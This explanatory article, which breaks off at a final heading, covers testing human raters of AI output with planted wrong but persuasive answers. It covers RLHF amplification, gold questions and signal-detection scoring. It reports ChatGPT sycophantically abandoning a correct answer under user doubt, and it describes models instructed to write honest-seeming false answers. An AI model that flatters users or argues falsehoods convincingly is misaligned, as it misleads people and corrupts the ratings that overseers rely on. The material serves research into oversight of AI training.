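# Screening raters of AI output with planted wrong but persuasive answers

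## Why raters are tested on wrong but convincing answers

Companies that develop AI language models pay people to judge what the models write. These raters, whom papers also call annotators, labellers or evaluators, approve or reject a single answer, or pick the better of two. Developers use the judgements to evaluate and train models. Raters sometimes approve wrong answers, and a well-argued wrong answer gives them more reason to. One response is to test raters on items where the tester knows the correct verdict and has made the wrong answer look right. The tester can then use the results to select raters, train them or decide how much weight to give their judgements.

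### How a rating becomes a training signal

Most developers train on ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. Raters see several responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict those choices. It scores each response to a prompt, with higher scores for the kind of response that raters tend to prefer. Finally, the developer trains the AI model to write responses that score well. The reward model replaces the raters in this last step, so their judging habits, good and bad, affect the scores of answers that no rater has seen.

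A question about rice shows how this can go wrong. Sharma and colleagues print an exchange in which a user asks ChatGPT which country was the largest producer of rice in 2020. The model answers China, which is correct. The user expresses doubt, and the model apologises and switches to India. Now suppose that a rater has to choose between two answers to the same question. One consists of the word "China". The other reads:

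> India was the largest producer of rice in 2020. It exports more rice than any other country, supplying buyers across Asia, Africa and the Middle East. No country could export that much every year without growing more rice than anyone else.

The claim about exports is true, but the last sentence wrongly treats exports as a measure of the harvest. China grew more rice than India that year and ate nearly all of it at home. The ground truth, meaning the correct verdict established independently of the rater, is that the India answer is wrong. A rater may still choose it out of ignorance or haste, or because the argument is persuasive.

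The effect on training follows from the standard mathematics. Many reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60 raters in 100 choose India, the fitted difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in India's favour. The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalises drift away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give its ideal solution:

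π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability after training, and β measures how strongly training favours high reward. With only two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the India answer by 1.5 to the power β. A model that gave that answer 10% of the time before training would give it 46% of the time after training at β = 5, and 86% at β = 10. A modest change in who does the rating can reverse the direction of training. If only 40 raters in 100 had chosen India, training at β = 5 would have cut that answer's share from 10% to about 1.4%.

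A real reward model has to generalise from many such comparisons. It can't check the answers against a table of harvests, and the visible difference between them is that one has a confident tone and a supporting argument. If raters prefer such answers often enough when they are wrong, the reward model learns to reward the tone and argument themselves, which gives the AI model an incentive to be convincing on other subjects too.

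Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training increases a behaviour exactly when the starting model's answers that show more of it tend to get a higher weight, where the weight grows exponentially with reward. They study sycophancy, by which they mean agreeing with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any bounded measure of behaviour. In the example, if the starting model almost never says India, training has very little to amplify.

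### Gold questions and what they were built to catch

Checking raters against known answers predates RLHF. A gold question is any item with a known answer that a tester uses to score a rater. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes how CrowdFlower used gold questions. The company distributed small online tasks to workers on marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers judged whether a retailer's search results matched what shoppers had typed. For example, an iPhone case did not count as a match for the query "iphone".

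Before paid rating began, each worker took an entry test of 20 gold items, and those who failed received no pay. Of the 149 workers who took the test, 116 passed. They then saw five gold items for every 20 ordinary ones. Workers saw an explanation after a wrong answer, and those with low accuracy were warned and then blocked.

Le and colleagues meant the explanations to help honest workers, who may misunderstand what the client wants, and the block to stop dishonest workers, who click through as fast as possible to collect the money. Other researchers at the time kept their gold questions hidden and used them afterwards to estimate each worker's error rate. Le and colleagues cite a film-rating task in which weighting workers by that rate raised accuracy from 95% to 99.8%. *Programmatic Gold* (Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues, 2011) then described how to produce gold questions in bulk by inserting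 known errors into correct data.

In the 2010 experiment, workers also noticed which answer was usually right on the gold questions and carried that expectation into the rest of the work. Majority-vote accuracy was highest, at 87.67%, in the group whose gold answers were most evenly mixed. Similarly, if a tester plants only wrong answers, raters may simply learn to reject answers.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to preference labelling for language models. This is harder than labelling search results because two careful people can prefer different answers. The paper's theory implies that gold questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary items. In experiments on Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the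 usual survey checks, which tell respondents to give a particular answer.

In one version of their mathematical model, an annotator is committed with some probability. A committed annotator chooses as an ideal annotator would, and an uncommitted one picks at random. This assumes that annotators fail only through lack of effort, so the model doesn't account for someone who reads both rice answers carefully and chooses India because the point about exports seemed sound.

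### What changes when the wrong answer is made to persuade

An ordinary gold question on rice might offer "China" and "India" with no argument for either. Adding the export argument makes it a planted deceptive item, a gold question in which someone has made a wrong answer or flawed argument look right. Raters who read the argument and think about it may do worse on this item than on the plain version, while raters who click at random will do no worse.

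*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) contains items of this type, although they test AI models that act as judges. In one pair, the correct answer says plainly that nothing in particular happens to a phone left charging past 100%. The wrong answer says that the phone dies and cites a 2021 paper as the source. Such an item becomes a persuasion honeypot if a tester hides it among a human rater's ordinary work.

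Scoring a rater on these items takes more than one number. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater approves, and the persuasion effect is how much that rate rises when the wrong answers come with arguments. If a rater approves 4 of 20 wrong answers without an argument and 9 of 20 with one, the false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 45%, so the persuasion effect is 25 percentage points.

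Neither figure is safe to use alone. Someone who approves everything has a persuasion effect of zero, and someone who rejects everything has a perfect false acceptance rate. The tester therefore needs correct answers in the mix as well, in order to separate response bias, which is a general readiness to approve or reject, from sensitivity, which is how well the rater tells right from wrong. The usual measure of sensitivity is

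d′ = z(share of right answers approved) − z(share of wrong answers approved)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A rater who approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a d′ of 2.1. Another who approves 98% and 45% has a d′ of 2.2. The two discriminate about equally well, but the rater with the 45% false acceptance rate says yes more readily and would send many more wrong answers into training with approval.

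### Evidence that manner sways raters

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of AI answers to see which errors raters caught. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers marked a sample themselves to estimate the ground truth.

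| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' ranking is the reverse of the researchers'. The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Hesitant answers tended to be shorter, and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The exact gap is uncertain because the researchers' figures rest on roughly 60 answers per tone, and Hosking and colleagues accept that their own marks are not strictly unbiased.

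In an earlier round with a similar set-up, crowdworkers saw some pairs in which one answer belonged to a different prompt, and they rated the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time. Carelessness is therefore not an obvious explanation for why raters accept wrong but convincing answers. A check for misplaced answers catches raters who aren't reading, but it doesn't show whether raters who pass will trust a false answer that is stated confidently.

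Sharma and colleagues ran a test closer to a planted deceptive item. They collected 266 misconceptions, had a model write 4,096 answers agreeing with each one, and kept the answer that a preference model scored highest. For each misconception, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between this answer and one that corrected the mistake and explained why. This follows a design called sandwiching, which tests people on questions that they cannot settle alone but that experts or better-informed people can. The workers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

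In the same study, Sharma and colleagues gave the pairs to the preference model that Anthropic, an AI company, had used to train Claude 2. On the hardest misconceptions, the model scored the wrong answer higher 45% of the time. Across the whole set, it scored the wrong answer higher 95% of the time when the correct answer came with no explanation, as in the rice example. Sharma and colleagues call the dataset a proof of concept and recommend a larger one with more thorough fact-checking.

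Later work on explanations points the same way. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), 475 people used online research to check individual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They were right 75.1% of the time on average, although the researchers had already filtered the pool for general competence. In further experiments, some raters also had an AI assistant. Those who saw its explanation, verdict and confidence relied on it too much, while those who saw only search results and quoted evidence did not. This is indirect evidence on planted answers, because the explanations came from the assistant and not from the answer under review, but it suggests that a verdict with reasons attached sways raters more than the underlying evidence does.

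The evidence on agreeable answers is more mixed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, but these users were not paid raters. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset of ratings and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

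In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) went back to the Anthropic dataset and added two others, using an AI grader that took account of whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

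When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable answer in Chatbot Arena but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to who the raters are, what examples they see and what they are asked to do. If the raters account for much of the difference, choosing them carefully could help. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, and the comparison cannot separate those influences from that of the raters. The study also measured agreement with the user, not persuasiveness, so its result does not bear directly on the finding about assertive answers.

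## Deciding what the test should measure

A rater can approve the wrong answer about rice for at least four reasons. They may not have read it. They may have read it but not known which country grows the most rice. They may have leaned towards China until the answer's point about exports changed their mind. Or they may approve almost anything that looks reasonable.

A tester who records only the approval can't tell which of these causes led to it, and each calls for a different response. Warnings and blocks, which CrowdFlower used, suit people who approve without reading. Someone who lacks the knowledge may need time to search, or questions on another subject. Someone misled by arguments may need practice in checking them, and someone who approves out of habit may only need clearer instructions about when to reject.

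### Four causes and the items that separate them

The tester can separate the causes by keeping the question the same and varying the answer.

| Item | Example | Cause it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously wrong answer | "Iceland" | Inattention |
| Wrong answer without an argument | "India" | Missing knowledge |
| The same wrong answer with an argument | "India", with the point about exports | Being persuaded |
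| Correct answer with an argument | "China", with the point that it feeds a huge population mostly from its own harvest | A habit of approving |

The evidence comes from comparing approval rates across the items. Anyone who reads "Iceland" will reject it, so approvals there show roughly how often a rater isn't reading. The one-word answer "India" includes no argument, so a rater who rejects "Iceland" but approves "India" probably doesn't know the answer. If approvals rise further when the argument is added, the argument caused the rise, because nothing else changed. Approval rates on correct answers show whether the rater's approvals depend on correctness at all.

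The invented figures below show the pattern of approvals that each cause would produce on its own.

| Rater | Obviously wrong | Wrong, no argument | Same wrong answer, argued | Correct, argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't read and clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lacks the knowledge | 2% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Is easily persuaded | 2% | 20% | 55% | 90% |
| Habitually approves | 5% | 60% | 60% | 98% |

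Real raters will show a mix of these patterns, and the causes interact. Someone who knows that China grows the most rice is hard to persuade otherwise, so a rater may resist misleading arguments about farming but fall for ones about medicine.

The persuasion effect is the difference between the two middle columns. For the easily persuaded rater, it is 55% − 20%, or 35 percentage points. The subtraction removes the approvals the rater would have given anyway, out of ignorance or a general readiness to approve.

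But inattention can hide the effect. If the same rater clicked at random on half of the items, both rates would move halfway towards 50% and the measured effect would fall to 17.5 points. The rater would look more resistant to persuasion because they were reading less. A low persuasion effect is therefore reassuring only if the rater also rejects the obviously wrong answers. The effect is also capped for a rater who approves many bare wrong answers. If they approve 80% of them, it can't exceed 20 points.

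A rater who sees "India" twice, once with the argument and once without, will probably notice the repetition. To avoid this, the tester can divide the questions into two sets of similar difficulty. Half of the raters see the first set without arguments and the second set with them, and the other half see the reverse. Each question then appears in both forms across the group, but an individual's score still compares different questions, so it depends on how well the tester matched the two sets.

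### Separating discernment from readiness to approve

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, gives a more exact way to account for a rater's habit of approving. It assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of correctness, and that the strength of this impression is normally distributed for both wrong and right outputs, with the same spread but a higher average for right ones. The rater approves whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold.

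Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, and the earlier formula gives its value. Response bias, c, describes where the rater puts the threshold. If H is the share of right outputs that the rater approves and F is the false acceptance rate, then

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A c of zero puts the threshold midway between the two averages. A negative c means the rater approves readily, and a positive c means the rater demands more before approving.

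Consider two raters, X and Y.

| | Rater X | Rater Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs approved | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 30% | 10% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Response bias, c | −0.4 | 0.9 |

A tester who planted only wrong outputs would see rater X accept 30% of them and rater Y accept 10%, and would choose Y, the worse judge. Given 100 right and 100 wrong outputs, X would judge 160 correctly and Y only 120, because Y would reject 70 of the right outputs and X only 10.

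Choosing Y wouldn't make the approved outputs any more reliable either. X would approve 120 outputs, 30 of them wrong, and Y would approve 40, 10 of them wrong, so a quarter of the approved outputs would be wrong in both cases. The two shares would be equal for any mix of right and wrong outputs, because both raters approve right outputs three times as often as wrong ones. Y would also mistakenly reject 70 of the 100 right outputs, compared with 10 for X, and in RLHF those rejections would train the model away from correct answers.

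If X became stricter but stayed equally discerning, then by the same formulas X could match Y's false acceptance rate of 10% and still approve 70% of right outputs. This is a reason to select raters mainly on sensitivity and adjust their thresholds afterwards through instructions or feedback.

Real data show a pattern close to rater Y's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which 1,229 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions and spotting faked videos. When the advice contradicted a person's own first judgement, people adopted it in only 34% of the cases where it was correct and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These rates imply a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. These people would score 80% on a test made only of wrong advice, even though they could barely tell good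 advice from bad.

Berger and colleagues compared this with asking a second person who had not seen the AI's advice. That person agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and opposed it in 47% of those where it was wrong. Roughly 34 of every 100 decisions were disagreements, with the AI right in 21 and wrong in 13. The people with advice settled about 18 of the 34 correctly, and the second person about 21. The second person therefore did better overall, despite a worse record when the AI was wrong. These cases don't match rating perfectly, because people who have already committed to an answer may defend it, whereas a rater usually starts without one.

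The formulas fail when a rater approves none or all of the items of one type, because z is then infinite. This happens often on short tests. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common remedy called a log-linear correction. The standard version adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of items, so 0 out of 10 becomes 0.5 out of 11, or 4.5%.

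Participants in that study could also answer "not sure", and the researchers left those answers out of the calculation. A tester who does the same should report how often each rater gave that answer, because raters could raise their sensitivity by declining to judge the difficult items.

Many rating tasks ask for a choice between two answers. If one is right and the other wrong, a rater's general readiness to approve has no effect, because the rater has to reject one of them. In the same model, the chance of choosing the right answer is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a share. X would choose correctly about 90% of the time and Y about 70%, so the tester would pick the better judge. But raters can still habitually choose the longer answer or the one with reasons. If the wrong answer always comes with the argument, raters can pass by choosing the plainer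 one, so some pairs should include the argument with the right answer instead.

### Whether an argument misleads raters or makes them lenient

A large persuasion effect can mean that arguments make a rater worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or only that they make the rater approve more answers of both kinds.

An experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why the difference matters. In word puzzles containing misleading cues, 290 people judged whether a theme was present among 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and some saw the recommendation with an explanation. Compared with people who worked alone, those who saw only the recommendation had a c that was 0.19 lower, and those who also saw an explanation had a c that was 0.34 lower, meaning both groups needed less evidence to say the theme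 was present. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy changed significantly, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the shift.

Benk and Miller also found that people with more knowledge of the task had higher sensitivity but did not differ in threshold. This supports treating missing knowledge and the habit of approving as separate causes, and suggests that choosing experts won't remove the habit. The evidence is limited because each person judged only 20 puzzles, and because saying that a theme is present differs from accepting someone else's argued answer.

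To apply the distinction to raters, the tester also needs to include correct answers without arguments. Suppose the rater with the 35-point persuasion effect approves 70% of these. If adding arguments raises that figure to 93%, the rater's d′ is about 1.4 with or without them, and the arguments have only lowered the rater's threshold for approval. If the figure stays at 70%, d′ falls from 1.4 to 0.4 with arguments, and the rater has lost most of the ability to tell right from wrong. The persuasion effect is 35 points in both cases. In the first case, a warning that fluent answers may be wrong might be enough, but in the second the rater needs to learn how to find the fault in an argument.

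### Gold questions built to measure effort

Liu and colleagues designed their gold questions around a single cause of bad ratings, the annotator's level of commitment, θ. In the version of their model where uncommitted annotators pick at random, θ is the probability that an annotator is committed on a given item. If a committed annotator always gets the gold questions right, the chance of a correct answer is θ + (1 − θ)/2, since half of the random picks are also correct. An annotator who answers 18 out of 20 correctly then has an estimated θ of 0.8.

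A company can't observe θ directly, so it offers base pay plus a bonus for annotators whose estimated θ reaches a pass mark. Annotators then decide how hard to work by weighing their chance of the bonus against the effort required. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. In the model, annotators dislike uncertain pay, so if careful annotators sometimes lose the bonus through bad luck, the company has to offer more to keep them.

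Adding gold questions should reduce the role of luck, but by less than ordinary statistics would predict. If effort stayed fixed at a level above the pass mark, the chance of an unlucky failure would fall exponentially with the number of gold questions, n. But a longer test is also more predictable, so annotators can ease off towards the pass mark and still expect to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that a company can set the pass mark and bonus so that annotators choose the effort it wants, and that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks in proportion to

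1 / √(n log n)

The paper also shows that no pass-or-fail scheme can improve on this rate in the worst case. The gap between the company's result and the ideal, in which it could dictate effort, shrinks at least this fast, but going from 25 gold questions to 100 divides the bound on the gap by only about 2.4. Paying annotators according to their average score would close the gap faster, in proportion to 1/n, but would give the company less control over how much effort they choose. In practice, the paper recommends using a few tens of gold questions, or up to about a hundred.

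If careful people disagree about a question, a wrong answer to it says little about effort. To find questions with certain answers, Liu and colleagues use a reward model. For each pair of answers, the reward model gives a probability that people prefer A to B, and the certainty of the pair is

certainty = 2 · |P(A preferred to B) − ½|

The reward model's certainty score ranges from 0 (undecided) to 1 (fully certain). The company uses the pairs with the highest scores as its gold questions, ideally after experts have checked them. The researchers tested this rule on six preference datasets. In most of them, the model's choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time among the tenth of pairs with the highest scores.

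They then recruited 90 people on Prolific and asked them to choose the safer of two AI responses to prompts such as a request for help smuggling weapons. Each person judged nine pairs, two of which were gold questions, and earned a bonus for getting both gold questions right. For 45 people, the gold questions were ordinary pairs on which the reward model gave a probability above 0.9999. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select, as in survey checks that say "select the first option". The researchers measured quality by accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

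| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair with a certain answer | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The difference between the two gaps is only about four points, and with 45 people per version it could be due to chance.

The instructed questions may also have failed some careful raters. The added sentence appeared inside the prompt that people were judging, and in one printed example it directed them to the response that explained how to make a former partner feel bad. A conscientious rater who kept to the task and chose the safer response would have failed. Counting such raters among those who failed could have narrowed the gap for instructed questions.

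### Why certain items tend to leave out persuasive ones

Liu and colleagues did not test items with persuasive wrong answers, but their rule probably removes most of them. A reward model learns from raters' choices, so when an argument divides raters, the model should give a probability closer to one half. If 60 raters in 100 choose India, the probability is 0.6 and the certainty is 0.2. The gold questions in the Prolific experiment had a certainty above 0.9998, so the rice question would not have been selected.

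The problem is worse when an argument convinces nearly every rater, because the reward model may then favor the wrong answer with near certainty, and the company could adopt the question with the wrong answer marked as correct. Experts who check the selected questions would probably catch this error, but they wouldn't recover the rice question, because the rule would have discarded it before they saw the list.

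A reward model built on a capable language model may encode facts that many raters don't know, so it could give confident scores on some questions where raters are easily misled. A tester could measure how often this happens by applying the rule to a set of planted deceptive items and counting how many remain. The result from Sharma and colleagues is discouraging, since their preference model usually scored a well-argued misconception above a correct answer without an explanation. But that was a 2023 model, and the researchers had chosen the misconceptions to get high scores from it.

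The theory also assumes that effort moves people towards the correct answer. Another version of the model from Liu and colleagues makes this explicit by putting θ into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(r_A − r_B)))

At θ = 0 the annotator makes no effort and picks at random, and at θ = 1 the annotator is fully committed and follows the rewards. The paper treats these rewards as ideal scores, which would be higher for China. A company has to estimate them from people's choices, and in the rice example the estimated reward is 0.41 higher for India. With that estimate, the annotator chooses India 50% of the time at θ = 0 and 60% of the time at θ = 1, so extra effort produces more wrong answers.

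The seven pairs that measured quality in the experiment have the same limitation, because the researchers kept only pairs on which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 0.9. The results therefore show that gold questions with clear answers predict accuracy on other questions with clear answers. That helps identify raters who don't try, but it gives little evidence of whether those who pass would resist a good argument for a wrong answer.

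A "certain" answer can be one where the facts are beyond dispute or one that raters agree about. A planted deceptive item has to be certain in the factual sense but still divide raters, so its writer needs a source of truth other than a model of raters' preferences.

### Agreement with the researchers as a pass mark

Many teams have taken their own judgement as that source. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind chose raters for GopherCite, a model that answered questions and supported each answer with a quotation from a web page. Raters compared two answers at a time, marking whether each was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, and then said which they preferred. In the instructions, DeepMind warned them that the model was untrustworthy and might even lie, and told them not to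 look anything up.

The researchers first rated 20 comparisons themselves, then had 100 crowdworkers rate the same ones. The 24 crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time, both on the separate judgements and on the overall preference, became "super raters". Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who supplied all the ratings used for training.

Menick and colleagues also began each new experiment with a conventional check, which required raters to get three of four easy examples right. About 85% passed. That rate can't be compared exactly with the harder screen's 24%, because the groups were different, but the gap suggests that most people who failed the harder screen were reading the material and judging it differently from the researchers. The screen couldn't show whether a crowdworker disagreed because they misunderstood the instructions, were misled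 by an irrelevant quotation, or had different tastes. Controls like those described above would have separated some of these causes.

A more serious problem arises if a persuasive answer fools the researchers too. Suppose they chose the wrong answer in 4 of the 20 comparisons. A rater who got all 20 right would agree with them on only 16, or 80%, and miss the 85% pass mark, while a rater who made the same four mistakes would score 100%. The screen would favour people who are convinced by the same arguments as the researchers, and the reward model would learn their shared mistakes. More raters or a higher pass mark wouldn't help, because the raters who agreed most with the researchers would be the ones who shared the most errors with them.

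The paper doesn't show that this happened, but it does describe errors that the team's quality checks missed. The researchers tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a passage about the company's slogan. Raters marked 59.3% of the model's answers as both plausible and supported. In a separate evaluation, raters saw the answers without the quotations but with the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and marked only 22.2% as truthful and informative.

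The raters in these evaluations came from outside the super rater pool, and their comments suggest that many knew the claims were false. They had followed instructions to judge whether the evidence supported the answer, and a slogan does support "wings" in a sense. Menick and colleagues explain that their training data had not covered such cases, so the error never appeared in their quality checks. Persuasion was therefore probably not the main cause, but the consequence for a screen is similar. Measuring agreement with the researchers can reveal mistakes only on the kinds of item that the researchers included and judged correctly themselves.

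Researchers can themselves be swayed by the persuasive wrong answers they plan to show raters. They can reduce this risk by writing the answer key from independent facts before they read those answers.

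## Writing and checking the planted items

A tester can write a planted item by adding an error to a correct answer, or by choosing a wrong answer and telling a model to argue for it. Both methods settle the answer key before the item is written. Testers can also collect mistakes that AI models have already made or take items from a published set.

| Source of items | How the tester knows the fault | Realism | Common failure |
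|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that people insert into an answer | The person who makes the change records it | A model wrote the text, but not the error | The errors are of kinds that models seldom make |
| Wrong answers that a model argues for on instruction | The tester assigns the wrong answer | The style is a model's own, but the deception is deliberate | The model refuses, argues weakly or writes something true |
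| Mistakes that models make unprompted | An expert, an answer key or an automatic test finds it | High | The most persuasive mistakes go unnoticed and never reach the collection |
| Published sets of flawed solutions | Experts check the items before publication | Depends on how the set's makers produced the flaws | Anyone can look up the answers |

### Inserting errors by hand

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, developed a detailed procedure for inserting errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, needed code with known bugs to train CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in other models' work. They paid contractors to produce it in four steps:

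1. The contractor takes a programming question and the code that ChatGPT wrote in reply.
2. The contractor edits the code to introduce a subtle bug. In one example, a function should make several separate empty lists. After the edit it makes several references to a single list, so a change to one changes them all.
3. The contractor explains the bug in writing, as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
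4. The contractor runs a critic model on the code three times. If the critic reports the bug every time, the contractor tries a trickier one. If at least one attempt misses it, the contractor submits the code.

The contractors came from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training and reported a median of five years' Python experience. OpenAI replaced the critic with a newer one twice during the project and did not strictly enforce the last step. Even so, the check made the bugs noticeably harder for critics and the researchers to find.

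The three-attempt rule is lenient. If the critic finds a given bug with probability q on each attempt, the chance that at least one attempt misses it is

1 − q³

A bug that the critic finds in 80% of attempts (q = 0.8) would pass 49% of the time. A tester who wants harder items could require the critic to miss the bug in all three attempts. The same bug would then pass with probability (1 − q)³, which is less than 1%.

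The tester can compare a rater's reasons with the written explanation. This helps because the contractors started from ChatGPT's answers, which could already contain other bugs, and a rater who rejects the code may have noticed one of those and missed the planted one. Contractors who compared two critiques of the same code also agreed with each other more often when they had a description of the bug.

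Editing can also leave traces, such as a line in a different style, that let a rater spot a planted item without understanding the bug. To check for such traces, McAleese and colleagues trained models of various sizes to tell edited code from untouched code. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces, although larger models did better.

OpenAI then had a second contractor review the edited code without help. Reviewers could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, but also reported more bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues plot the catch rates without giving exact figures, but in one chart, several versions of the models catch roughly 70% to 80% of the inserted bugs. The researchers attribute the contractors' lower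 catch rate mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

These were 2024 models from the GPT-4 family. A tester who repeats the procedure needs a current critic, because a bug that got past a 2024 model may be easy for a newer one to catch. OpenAI has since made automated review part of its routine. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, arguing that AI systems now produce more code than people can check thoroughly.

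### Collecting mistakes that models make unprompted

For comparison, McAleese and colleagues assembled a set of natural bugs, taken from cases where a rater had given ChatGPT's code a low score and described a clear problem. Unaided contractors wrote complete reviews more often for this code than for the code with inserted bugs, but less often than CriticGPT did. In the chart of model versions, roughly 45% to 70% of the contractors' reviews were complete. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average.

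In blind comparisons, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, but only 63% for natural ones. One likely reason is that OpenAI had trained CriticGPT mostly on inserted bugs, and it learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among them. Raters who practise only on inserted errors might learn to do the same.

Natural errors are more realistic, but raters had already caught every bug in this set. The set therefore leaves out the mistakes that fool raters, which are the ones needed to test persuasion.

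Answers that raters have already approved are a better place to look for persuasive errors. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked as flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

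The answers behind that 24% are promising test items, since each contains an apparent mistake that a working rater missed. But a critique can also be wrong and persuasive, so some reviewers may have accepted a problem that wasn't there. An expert would have to confirm each mistake before the tester used the answer.

Where an automatic test exists, it can replace the expert. The same team sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard competition programming problems and ran them against the competition's test suite. They paired a solution that passed with one that failed and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. This method produces natural errors that are hard to see but indisputable.

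### Telling a model to argue for a wrong answer

A model can write an argument for India as the largest rice producer in seconds, and because a model wrote it, it reads like AI output. The main difficulty is that models don't always follow instructions. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to give a factually incorrect answer in a way that appeared honest. A separate AI monitor judged between 69% and 100% of the responses to be deceptive, depending on the model and the set of questions. On one set, it judged 89% of responses from Alibaba's Qwen model to be deceptive when the instruction asked for a plainly stated falsehood, and 73% when it asked for an honest-seeming one.

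The models also scored each answer for how firmly they could defend it. Asad and colleagues showed student volunteers pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt, without the scores. In 78% of the comparisons, the volunteers said they would be more likely to follow the answer with the higher score. A tester could therefore generate several arguments for the same wrong answer and keep the one the model scores highest. Sharma and colleagues used a similar method when they picked the best of 4,096 answers for each misconception, but this version would require fewer answers. However, the volunteers compared only deceptive answers, so the result doesn't show that they would have preferred a deceptive answer to a correct one.

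Sometimes the supposed falsehood is true. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted four language models to write misleading stories about recent events and kept those that another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated as credible and likely to spread. Two annotators then checked 150 of the stories:

| Verdict | Stories |
|---|---|
| True | 114 |
| Unverifiable | 28 |
| Misleading | 8 |
| Verifiably false | 0 |

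A tester who planted these stories as false items would penalise raters for approving true statements. To prevent this, the tester should assign a specific wrong answer, such as "India", and check it against production figures before the model writes anything. The tester should also check the supporting claims, because a model may invent a statistic to support the answer. A rater who rejects the answer because of an invented statistic has done something useful, but hasn't shown that they would see through the argument about exports.

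A model that argues for a wrong answer on instruction may also write differently from one that makes the same mistake unprompted.

### Using a published set

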